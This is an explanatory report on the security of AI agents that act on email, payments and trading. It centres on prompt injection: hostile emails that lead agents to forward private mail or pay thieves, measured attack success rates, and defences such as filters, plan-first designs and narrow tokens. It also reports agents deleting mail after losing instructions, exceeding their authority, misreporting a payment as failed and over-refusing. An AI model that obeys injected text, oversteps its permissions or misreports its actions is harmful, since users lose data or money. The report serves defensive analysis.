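In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how people use its models and its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session the figure was over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber, which also gives an overall approval rate of 93%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki. Many had apparently switched from checking each step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in.

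Anthropic interprets the change as steadily growing trust. In the text reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), it acknowledges that Claude Code asks about every action by default, so some users may just have been changing a setting that never suited them. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time, so repeated approval may instead reflect fatigue or habit. The figures fit both this explanation and growing trust, because logs record clicks but not whether users read the prompts.

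The 93% approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers were paying attention either. If only 1% of an agent's proposals were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99%. To measure attention, researchers would have to plant harmful proposals among the ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones reviewers approved.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched approvals off, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both problems. People rarely report accidents that a prompt prevented, so these figures don't measure how often approval works.

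Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that Claude Code did so about twice as often as people interrupted it. This helps, but an agent asks only when it notices that something is unclear. Yue's agent lost its instruction during compaction, so nothing about the instruction could prompt it to ask.

Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, and they often watch the agent work. Someone whose agent handles email while they are at lunch can't rely on interrupting it, so turning off approvals is riskier for them than for the users Anthropic studied.

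### Sixty questions a day

Suppose an agent asks its user to approve 60 actions a day, and 1% of them would do harm. Reading each request properly takes 30 seconds, which adds up to half an hour a day and more than 180 hours a year. Glancing at each one takes three seconds, which adds up to three minutes a day.

The agent proposes about 219 harmful actions a year. A careful reader who catches 90% lets 22 through, while someone who glances and catches 10% lets 197 through. Few people will spend half an hour a day on prompts when 99 in 100 turn out to be fine, so most users would probably end up closer to 197.

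Now suppose only six of the 60 actions are irreversible, such as sent messages and payments, and the agent asks only about those. The user can read all six properly in the same three minutes. If harm is equally common among reversible and irreversible actions, about 22 of the year's irreversible actions would be harmful. Careful reading misses two of them, compared with 20 when the user glances at all 60 requests. The other 197 harmful actions go ahead unreviewed, but the user can reverse them if somebody notices in time, and glancing would have caught only about 20 of them.

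### Ways to ask less often

In this example, asking only about irreversible actions makes the best use of the user's attention. Real jobs may have even fewer irreversible actions. In the 98-action run described earlier, only two actions changed anything outside the agent's own records. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as irreversible. Moving one email to the trash is easy to undo, but trashing thousands over several weeks may not be, because the service will have emptied the trash before anyone looks. So the software also needs to ask when an agent takes an unusually large number of reversible actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could reverse the action, which would help people decide which prompts to read most carefully.

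A user can also approve a plan before the agent starts work. Yue could have judged one proposal to trash everything older than 15 February far more easily than hundreds of separate deletions. Plan approval also helps when harm builds up over several steps. A user may approve copying a client list into a document and, an hour later, sharing that document with a supplier, because each step looks harmless on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a related remedy, a prompt that links each new request to the relevant earlier actions and shows their combined effect.

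A plan limits an agent only if software checks the agent's later actions against it. The check is easy when the plan lists 400 specific messages and hard when the plan is "clean up old mail". The participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents do more than they were asked to without breaking any permission. Plans also go out of date. If a user approves paying a plumber $430 and the invoice comes to $480, the agent should have to ask again, even if it has found a good reason for the difference.

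With delayed sending, the agent acts without asking, but the software holds each message for a set time so that the user can cancel it. How well this works depends on how often the user checks. If the delay is 30 minutes and the user checks the outgoing mail every two hours, they will see only a quarter of the messages in time to cancel them. A two-hour delay would let them see every message but would delay every reply by two hours. A delay of a few seconds is enough for a person who has just noticed a typing error, but it gives almost no protection against an agent that writes while its user is busy. For deletions, the trash folder already provides a delay of weeks with almost no inconvenience, and it may have protected Yue's mail better than any of her messages did.

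The last method is to have a second model review the actions. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes how OpenAI's programming agent Codex can pass the final approval to a separate reviewer agent. A model doesn't get tired of prompts. Suppose it caught 70% of the harmful actions in the 60-a-day example and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. The user would see only the flagged actions, three or four a day, and about one in eight would be harmful instead of one in 100, so the user would have a reason to read the requests. But about 66 harmful actions a year would go ahead without a person seeing them.

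Those rates are invented, but real reviewers also make mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated reviewers missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. A second model may also share the first one's errors, as models did in Toloka's office tests.

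The information a reviewer receives may matter as much as the choice of reviewer model. Chen had models continue work from one another's summaries and found that the summary made more difference than the model acting on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summary and in 53% when it used one written by DeepSeek's model. A reviewer that received the same incomplete summary as Yue's agent would have had no reason to object to the deletions. A reviewer needs the user's original instructions, which the harness can copy directly from the saved conversation.

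## How do hostile messages limit what an agent can be trusted with?

Even an agent that remembers all of its user's instructions can go wrong by following someone else's. Anyone who knows an email address can send text to it, and an agent working through that mailbox will read the text. If a message contains what looks like an order, the agent may carry it out. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines prompt injection as instructions in outside content intended to make a model do something its user didn't request.

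### How a stranger's text becomes an order

A mail program can display a message that reads "delete everything" without deleting anything, because it keeps commands separate from the text it displays. A language model lacks this separation, because the harness gives it the user's request and strangers' emails as one text. The harness can label each part, but the model still has to interpret the labels and may get them wrong. NIST, the US government's standards institute, treats the lack of a clear line between trusted instructions and untrusted data as a new form of an old security problem.

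Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize their inbox. One email contains hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

Criminals have started sending phishing emails designed to manipulate both the reader and the reader's AI assistant, according to findings by the security company Barracuda reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). OpenAI says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the plausible stories con artists tell. These attacks are hard to tell apart from ordinary business because a plumber's genuine invoice also asks for money by a certain date. An agent that ignored every request in an email could not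 pay that invoice.

### Three permissions that are dangerous together

The harm a hostile message can do depends on what the agent can do after reading it. The worst case requires access to private data, exposure to strangers' text, and a way to send data or money out, a combination Willison named the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. An agent with all three can read a hostile message, collect the user's private information and send it to the attacker in a single task. Most email agents have all three from the start, because a mailbox holds both private data and strangers' text, and every reply sends something out.

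Removing any one of them prevents that theft, but other kinds of harm remain.

Suppose a bakery gives its agent a separate mailbox for customer enquiries and no access to the owner's own mail, calendar or bank account. A hostile message can't make the agent reveal the owner's tax return, because the agent can't reach it. But the message could still make the agent send emails in the bakery's name, such as a promise of a free wedding cake or an advertisement for a fake shop. The mailbox will also fill up with private data, such as customers' names and addresses, unless someone regularly clears it out. And the agent can't check the owner's calendar before it accepts an order.

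An agent with access to private mail might read only messages from approved senders, such as family, colleagues and an accountant. Ordinary software has to do this sorting, because a model would have to read a stranger's message to judge it. This keeps most hostile messages from reaching the model. Some will still get through, because a colleague may forward a stranger's email or lose control of an account, and shared documents, web pages and calendar invitations can also contain strangers' text. The user also has to deal personally with every new contact, such as a customer or plumber.

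An agent that cannot send anything out can still read the whole mailbox and write drafts for the user to send. The restriction has to cover web browsing too, since requesting a page sends information to the site. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, announced in February 2026, takes this approach by limiting or switching off risky features such as browsing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection*. An attacker could still get the agent to mislead its user, or to delete mail if it has that permission. A summary that reports a change in the plumber's bank details could persuade the user to pay $480 to a thief, even though the agent sent nothing.

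Payments allow a less drastic restriction. If an agent can pay only firms the user has paid before, a hostile message can't make it send money to the attacker's own account, though the message might make the agent overpay one of those firms.

### How often attacks succeed

AI companies publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's unusually detailed card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in 37 scenarios where a successful attack would cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or moving money. Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another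 company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Claude Opus 5.5, which followed on 22 September, did about as well as or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

Fable 5.1 resisted every attack when it worked through software tools, which is how most email agents work. When it operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts.

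A fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt. Anthropic therefore also reports tougher tests. In two of them, attacking software had trained on the same scenarios it was about to face. In the browsing test, professionals had prepared their attacks against an older Claude model. Fable 5.1's results were:

| Type of work | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached, with safeguards |
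|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.6% | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Operating a computer screen | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Programming, against the stronger of two attackers | 200 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |

Anthropic considers the programming test much harsher than real conditions, since real attackers don't know exactly what they will face and risk detection with each attempt. It also found that every successful attack in the test without safeguards was against Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a separate safety filter blocks Fable 5.1. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach. So an agent can be only as resistant to attack as the weakest model its maker might substitute, and users may not know which model is handling their email.

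None of the 1,100 web-browsing attempts succeeded. By the 3/n rule, the true success rate for attacks of this kind is below about 0.3%, though this limit would be higher if the ten attempts in each scenario were very similar.

OpenAI's figures also vary with the route of attack. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat but 3.77% of those hidden in outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The second figure is the relevant one for an email agent. But companies' figures are hard to compare. When VentureBeat compared four companies in mid-2026, only Anthropic showed how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts, and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

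Independent tests have generally found higher rates. *LivePI* (2026), published in May, includes 50 attacks that arrive by email. Between 2% and 20% of these succeeded, depending on which of five models ran the agent. Attacks through group chats worked on all five models, so an agent that is fairly safe with email may not be safe in a messaging app. *INFUSE* (2026), published in October, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average across a range of models, including some old ones. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5 and 8.4% with the much smaller GPT-5-Nano, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant.

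In the largest test, a public competition, 464 people made more than 271,000 attack attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if it caused a harmful action and hid it from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, and concludes that a company's training methods mattered more than a model's general ability.

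The rate at which attacks succeed against a model can change as attackers learn, even on the same benchmark. In July, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's September card put the figure for the same model at 4.8%. The September test included 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios, and an older model answered some of the requests.

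### Why a low rate still matters

A person who makes a mistake on one payment in 1,000 is reliable by most standards. But an attacker can keep trying. If each hostile message has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n messages succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each hostile message independently has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5% for 100 messages and 63% for 1,000.

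Attackers who can retry are much more likely to succeed, though less likely than the formula for independent attempts predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If attempts were independent, those figures would have been 38% and 99%. The difference arises because some situations are easy to exploit and others resist every attack, much as agents pass some tasks every time and fail others every time.

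The same dependence creates a different problem when an attacker sends one message to many people. If the message works on one agent, it will probably work on others that use the same model and harness. A 0.1% success rate across many different messages could mean that 999 in every 1,000 fail on every agent and one succeeds on nearly all of them.

The same attack success rate poses different risks to a user and to a company. Suppose each user receives 20 hostile messages a year and 0.1% of them succeed. Each user then has a 2% chance of a successful attack in a year, which many people would accept if the possible loss were small. A company with 10 million such users should expect about 200,000 successful attacks a year.

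A long run of failed attacks is only limited evidence that an agent is safe. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people tried to make an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 reveal a secret. About 6,000 attempts failed. By the 3/n rule, the success rate for attempts like those is probably below 0.05%, but at a rate of 0.05%, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of 1,000 messages succeeds. A criminal with money at stake may also be more skilled than the volunteers.

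### Training and filters

Companies train models to treat text from tools as information rather than orders. They generate many attacks, often with another model, and reward the model being trained for continuing with the user's task. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for weaknesses in the company's browser agent so that OpenAI can fix them before criminals find them.

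This training seems to have worked well. In February 2026, attackers who made 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a computer-screen test succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat. In a similar test Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1 in September, attackers succeeded in two of 14 scenarios, or 14%. The training causes users few problems unless a model becomes too suspicious. Such a model might dismiss a genuine legal restriction, as the ClawsBench agent did.

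Filters are separate programs that examine what enters the model or what it tries to do. Anthropic uses one to check the results of tool calls for text that looks like an injected instruction and another to block dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. Microsoft also marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

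A filter that stops hostile messages also blocks some legitimate work. Suppose a user receives 100 harmless messages a day and two hostile ones a month, and a filter catches 90% of the hostile messages but wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones. Each month it stops about 30 harmless messages and fewer than two hostile ones. If the user has to release each message by hand, they will soon do it out of habit. Because real attacks resemble ordinary requests, a filter that catches more of them will usually stop more genuine mail too.

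### Designs that fix the plan first

Training and filters make an attack less likely to succeed, but they can't rule it out. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, instead restricts what a successful attack can change. One model receives the user's request but none of the mail, and writes a short program. A second model reads the mail but has no tools, and can only fill in blanks in the program, such as an amount or a date. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks those origins against fixed rules before every action.

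When a user asks such an agent to pay the plumber's invoice if it matches the quote, the planning model writes the steps: find both documents, extract the two amounts, compare them, and pay the plumber's saved account if they agree. A hostile email elsewhere in the mailbox can't add a step that forwards private messages, because the plan already exists. It might still cause the reading model to return a wrong amount. A rule against taking payment details from emails would protect the account number, and a spending cap would limit the loss.

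In the researchers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with a guarantee against this kind of attack, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The defence limits the agent more when requests are open-ended. In the original plumber example, the agent searched for the reason behind the extra $50 only after it had read the invoice. A planning model that couldn't read the mail would have had to anticipate that search. The defence doesn't work at all for a request such as "do what Anna asks in her email", because Anna's email has to determine the plan. Someone also has to write the rules, and the agent has to ask the user more questions when the rules are strict.

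Microsoft's FIDES, a related design, uses information flow control, in which software labels data by its source and sensitivity and blocks actions that would break a rule about those labels. PYMNTS reports that this prevents injection deterministically, meaning the protection doesn't depend on a model's judgement. It does depend on the labels and rules being right. If a rule lets the agent send client files to any address in the user's contacts, one wrong address there could leak them.

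### Is the remaining risk acceptable?

Willison thinks agents are vulnerable to hostile messages because of how language models work, so protection has to come mainly from limiting their permissions. He argued in October 2025 that blocking 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because a motivated attacker will look for one that still works. He was responding to OpenAI's case for defence in layers, which includes watching for attacks across all its users and blocking new ones quickly. He liked that measure because it shortens the time a successful attack keeps working, but it doesn't protect the first victims.

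The argument for layered defences has become stronger since then. In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that no agents were secure against these attacks (quoted in Willison, 2025). Eleven months later, in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) noted the improvement. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a post reproduced by Willison. The Decoder suggested that the problem might be solved for browser agents after Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, although OpenAI had acknowledged in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

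Willison agrees that training has made attacks much harder. He still advises against any system in which one could cause irreversible damage.

The measured rates narrow that objection but don't answer it. If the user with a 2% chance of a successful attack each year has an agent that can only pay familiar firms, up to a total of $500 a year, attacks on its payments cost at most $10 a year on average. Layered defences are enough in that case. If the agent can send anything in the mailbox to any address, the user has the same 2% chance of a loss that has no limit and that nobody can reverse. Such an agent should have to ask before it writes to a new address, however well its model scores.

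## What powers are agents given in practice?

Software can make an agent ask before it emails a new address only if the agent has no other way to send mail. Whether it has one depends on how the user gave it access. Most users either share a password or have the service issue a token, a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password.

### Passwords and tokens

A bank can't tell from a correct password whether the customer or an agent typed it. An agent that signs in with the customer's password can usually add a payee, raise the payment limit or change the password. Many banks send a code to the customer's phone before a large transfer, but an agent that reads the customer's messages may be able to read the code. The customer has to change the password to shut the agent out. The bank's records may show only that the customer signed in.

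A token can grant much narrower access. Suppose a user wants an agent to find invoices in a mailbox. The agent's maker sends the user to the mail service's own sign-in page, so the agent never receives the password. The mail service lists the requested permissions, such as reading messages, and issues a token for them if the user agrees. The harness attaches the token to every request, and the service checks its permissions. The agent can then read messages, but the service rejects any attempt to send one, regardless of what the model has read or forgotten. The user can cancel the token without affecting other programs, and the service can record which program took each action.

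Each service decides how finely to divide its permissions. Gmail has long offered a read-only permission, but its permission for writing drafts has also allowed sending. A user who wants an agent to draft emails but never send them therefore has to rely on the harness to withhold the sending tool.

ChatGPT has a second set of limits of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, they determine when ChatGPT can read from a connected account or act on it, but they don't change what the account's provider has granted. That grant can be broader than the user would like. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* explains that anyone who connects Google apps has to approve every permission ChatGPT requests for them, and can shorten the list only by connecting fewer apps. For example, a user can leave out the calendar, but can't connect the mailbox without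 approving all the permissions requested for it.

The ChatGPT setting should still work if the model misreads an email. It would not help if a thief stole the token, because Google would accept any request the token covers.

Some products now hide passwords from the model. Since 2 December 2026, ChatGPT dots can sign in to websites with saved logins once the user approves. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that the model never sees a login stored in the password manager 1Password. This prevents the model from leaking the password, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do on the site. After a sign-in, a website normally stores a cookie in the browser, a small file that identifies the user on later visits and works like a token with all of the user's powers.

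A dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. A user who approves a sign-in on Monday so that the agent can track a parcel may therefore also have enabled it to place an order on Wednesday. The shop treats the agent as a signed-in customer, so only OpenAI's other checks would make it ask the user again before ordering.

### What a spending cap is worth

Least privilege, the rule of granting only what the task needs, applies to money as well as email. Suppose a user wants an agent to buy about $150 of groceries a month. A prepaid card with $200 on it or the login to a bank account holding $20,000 would cover the groceries, but the login gives the agent access to far more money than it needs.

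If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of losing all the money it can reach, through the model's own error or a hostile message, the average loss is $20 a month with a bank login that reaches $20,000 and 20 cents with a card that holds $200. An agent with the bank login would have to be 100 times as reliable to match the card's average loss, and its worst case would still be $20,000. Confirming that degree of reliability would take hundreds of thousands of trials, while the user can confirm the card's limit by checking its balance.

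A card's balance doesn't limit total spending if the card refills automatically. If it tops up to $200 whenever it runs out, an agent that repeats a $200 order every day will spend $6,000 in a month. A monthly limit on top-ups prevents this.

Spending caps can block purchases the user wants. If the shopping comes to $210 in the week before a holiday and that exceeds the cap, the card will decline the order and the user will have to deal with it. A cap a little above normal spending is usually sensible. Caps also don't limit commitments to pay later. An agent can reserve a hotel room without paying anything, and the hotel may still charge for the room if the guest doesn't turn up.

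A payment system can also cap a single purchase. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the technical rules for an earlier ChatGPT checkout system, describes a token that works once, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. If the user approves $86 of groceries and the token is limited to that amount for the next hour, a thief who copies it can't spend more than $86.

### Rules in plain words

Users of OpenAI's dots choose what the agent can do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to *Getting started with your dot*. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes two more controls: Custom Rules, which record the user's preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. OpenAI also limits some financial actions taken through plugins, which are add-ons from outside companies, to adults with a US-registered ChatGPT account, according to *Connected apps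 in ChatGPT*.

Grok Bot, an agent from the AI company xAI, has a similar pair of controls. According to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, last updated on 23 November 2026, a program called Auto Review checks each action in advance and either lets it run, as it does with most actions, or asks the user. Users can also write up to 20 rules in ordinary language for actions that the bot should ask about and another 20 for actions that it can take alone.

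If an action matches both a rule that allows it and a rule that tells the bot to ask first, the bot asks. For example, if a user lets the bot answer the plumber but also tells it to ask before writing to anyone outside the family, the user will see a reply to the plumber before it goes out. Auto Review also overrides a rule that allows an action if it finds another reason to stop. It considers the user's requests, but doesn't count text in an email or on a web page as a request. This should make it harder for an attacker to send a message that counts as approval for its own instructions.

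Such rules fall between an instruction and a permission. xAI saves them in the user's account, not just in the conversation, so context compaction shouldn't erase them. But a model still has to decide whether a rule about "anyone outside the family" covers a given action, and it can get that wrong. xAI acknowledges that Auto Review relies on a model and shouldn't replace least privilege.

Grok Bot also treats outgoing email differently depending on what prompted it. When the user asks in chat for a message from the bot's own address, the bot sends it as soon as Auto Review allows it. A message prompted by an incoming email or a scheduled job waits as a draft until the user presses Send, as does all forwarded mail. Requiring approval in these cases is sensible, since a hostile email could have prompted the message. But some overnight work won't get done, because approval requests from background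 work expire after 30 minutes, and the bot then doesn't act.

Other settings are less restrictive. Grok Bot can pay at checkout with a saved card without separate approval, and in the app's own chats the model can see the card's number and security code. A user who presses "Always allow" on one request also creates a lasting rule for similar requests, much as Robb did when he chose "Allow Always" for his Marketplace messages.

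All of a user's bots share one cloud computer and the websites signed in on it, so having one bot for shopping and another for email doesn't keep the two jobs separate. Deleting a bot leaves those websites signed in. To withdraw access completely, the user has to sign out of each website and cancel the bot's tokens at the services that issued them.

### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI set stricter rules for payments. It launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, at first for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US who use Dots. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents it as the first wallet that lets agents pay without the real card details and requires a security check for every purchase.

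Users of ChatGPT Wallet save a card in it. Whenever the agent wants to buy something, the wallet shows them what is in the order, how much it costs and which card will pay, and they confirm with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the card network then issues a payment token with its own number, security code and expiry date. Neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card. The wallet keeps a record of what the user approved, and the card's usual protections still apply to eligible disputes.

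The token limits the damage from a leaked number, and the security check should stop an agent from buying something without asking. But a fingerprint only proves who approved the purchase. The journalist whose hotel payment Muse wrongly reported as failed might well have approved the second booking too, believing the first hadn't gone through. The approval screen also might not show that another shop sells the same item for less.

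OpenAI intends to let users remove the check on each purchase. It expects them to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, category or time (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI and Visa had described a similar arrangement in June, in which users would set spending caps, restrict the agent to certain merchants and decide which purchases need approval, while Visa would handle fraud detection and refunds (Axios, 2026, *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*).

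With those limits, Wallet would act alone instead of waiting for approval. How well the limits protect the user will depend on details that OpenAI has not publicly settled. Card networks usually classify a payment by the type of shop, not by the item bought. If Wallet did the same, an agent limited to groceries could still spend the whole allowance on gift cards at a supermarket.

### Muse and Robinhood Agents

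Muse has separate checks for email and purchases, and it lets users limit a permission to one task, service or period. An expiry date is useful because people forget which permissions they have granted, but it doesn't reduce what the agent can do before that date.

Robinhood's cap on the size of each trade does little on its own if the agent can keep trading. With a $200 cap and a $2,000 account, an agent that bought and sold all night could make 100 purchases totaling $20,000, losing a little on each to the gap between buying and selling prices. The balance of the agent's separate account, which the customer sets by deciding how much to transfer, is therefore the more important limit.

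Sources differ on whether Robinhood's agents require approval for trades by default. According to one, customers must approve each trade unless they turn this off, but Roberts describes confirmation as something they "can also opt for". Customers may want to check the setting before putting money in.

Robinhood's product also gives customers a reason to turn approvals off. They can set up "Loops", standing instructions for the agent to check the market each morning and trade if certain conditions are met, or to look for opportunities overnight. An overnight strategy is of little use if each trade has to wait until the customer wakes up and approves it.

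The controls described so far leave these powers to each product:

| Product | Date | Can do alone | Needs approval | Can't do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | September 2026 | Anything covered by an "Allow Always" permission | Email and purchases, which have separate checks | Act outside the task, service or period the user has set |
| Robinhood Agents | 29 September 2026 | Research, and trades if approvals are off | Each trade, if approvals are on | Exceed the trade limit or use the customer's other money at Robinhood |
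| ChatGPT Wallet | 13 November 2026 | Prepare an order | Every purchase | See the real card details |
| Grok Bot | 23 November 2026 | Most actions, including payments with a saved card | Forwarded mail, mail prompted by background work, and anything under an "ask first" rule | See saved passwords |
| Dots | 2 December 2026 | Work the user has cleared, and return to sites where it is still signed in | Signing in with a saved login | Open websites that the user's settings exclude |

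Only Wallet requires a person's approval for every payment. Users of Robinhood Agents and Grok Bot can turn that approval off with a single setting.

### Banks that block outside agents

A bank can override all these settings by blocking the agent. In October 2026 several large American firms did so, including JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley (Beliūnas, 2026, *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*). Charles Schwab, one of the largest American stockbrokers, is also blocking unauthorised logins by agents such as Muse, Dots and Instinct (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*).

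Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that banks moved to restrict agents after detecting them in customers' accounts, and that some agents had attempted transactions, in breach of the banks' policies.

The only figure for the scale comes from Schwab. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, told Bloomberg TV that he receives weekly reports of blocked attempts by AI agents to access customer accounts, and that there were then dozens a week. InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (2026), a Ukrainian report, relays his remarks from Gizmodo. Wurster took the low number as a sign that people aren't yet ready to trust AI fully with their finances.

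That may be true, but there are simpler explanations. Muse was about six weeks old at the time, and only ChatGPT's more expensive plans included Dots. Schwab can also count only the attempts it recognises. A dot's browser runs on OpenAI's computers, so a bank may be able to identify it by where the connection comes from. An agent such as OpenClaw, which runs on the customer's own machine, would be harder to distinguish from the customer. Blocking may therefore work better against large companies' products than against homemade agents, which often have fewer safeguards.

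Wurster objects to customers giving chatbots their passwords because, he argues, neither the customer nor Schwab can then fully control what the outside system does. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes an alternative that Schwab is testing. Traders in a small pilot can connect one AI model to Schwab through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI programs to tools and data. Schwab controls the sign-in, and the model can't move clients' money. The firm plans to add more clients and models in the coming months.

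According to InternetUA, models connected this way will be able to see account balances and help with research. A customer could ask whether there is enough cash to cover a tax bill, and no error or hostile message could make the model send the payment to the wrong person through that connection. But if the same agent can also send email, a hostile message might still get it to reveal the balance.

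JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let outside agents into its systems because of the danger to customers. For now, the restriction applies to agents that retail customers use.

### Shops and airlines that refuse agents

Some companies also refuse to let agents buy things. Steele reports that Amazon moved almost immediately to stop Muse from shopping on its site. On 11 November United Airlines said it would block agents from booking tickets. Its policy also covers indirect access through travel agencies and fare-comparison sites.

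Other businesses turn agents away by accident. Constantin notes OpenAI's warning that websites may unintentionally block agents' purchases and that fraud systems may decline or cancel legitimate orders. OpenAI has published a guide for businesses on letting its agents through, and is working with several fraud-detection and payment companies on the problem.

When an agent works unsupervised, a late cancellation is worse for the user than a refusal at checkout. If a shop declines the order at once, the agent can report it or try another shop. If a fraud system cancels a train ticket two hours after the agent has reported it booked, the user may not find out until the day of travel. An agent that books travel should therefore check later that the booking still exists, and software should schedule the check so that it doesn't depend on the model's memory.

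### Security, or protection from competition?

The banks have a strong security case against sharing passwords with agents. A shared password gives an agent powers it doesn't need, hides which actions were the agent's, and can't be revoked for the agent alone. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists credentials, permissions and financial data as the matters in dispute. The banks also have money at stake, since a customer who shares a password may expect the bank to refund whatever the agent loses. Beliūnas argues that the customer may now bear the loss.

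The argument for allowing outside agents is that the money belongs to the customer, who can already authorise an accountant or a relative to deal with a bank and should be able to delegate the same work to a program. An outside agent can also work across accounts at different banks, which a bank's own assistant usually can't. For example, it can detect that the rent will leave an account at one bank before a salary reaches an account at another.

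The banks may also be protecting their own products. Schwab introduced an assistant called Charley in September, a month before its chief executive spoke publicly about blocking Muse. If customers could use any agent, they would have less reason to use Charley, and an agent that compared fees might advise them to leave Schwab.

The evidence for that motive is mixed. Schwab's own assistant doesn't trade either, and Wurster considers it too risky for any AI to make financial decisions without human approval. Schwab is also opening its systems to outside models through the pilot. Beliūnas reports that some of the banks now blocking agents are helping to design an official way for Meta's agents to gain access. These firms don't seem to want to block every outside agent permanently, although a bank that helps design the access can still favour its own assistant.

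Narrow tokens solve most of the problems that Wurster describes, so the case for refusing passwords doesn't justify refusing tokens as well. A bank that refuses both needs a better reason than security in general. Its motives could be tested by checking whether an outside agent can get the same read-only access as the bank's own assistant, on the same terms.

Without waiting for the banks to settle this, customers can download their statements for an agent or have the bank's transaction alerts sent to a mailbox that the agent reads. The agent can then spot a double payment or a missing salary without having a login that would let it move money.

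## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake?

When an agent sends money to the wrong person, the user, the bank, the company behind the agent or the recipient may bear the loss. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that US law doesn't hold software responsible, so the agent itself can't bear it.

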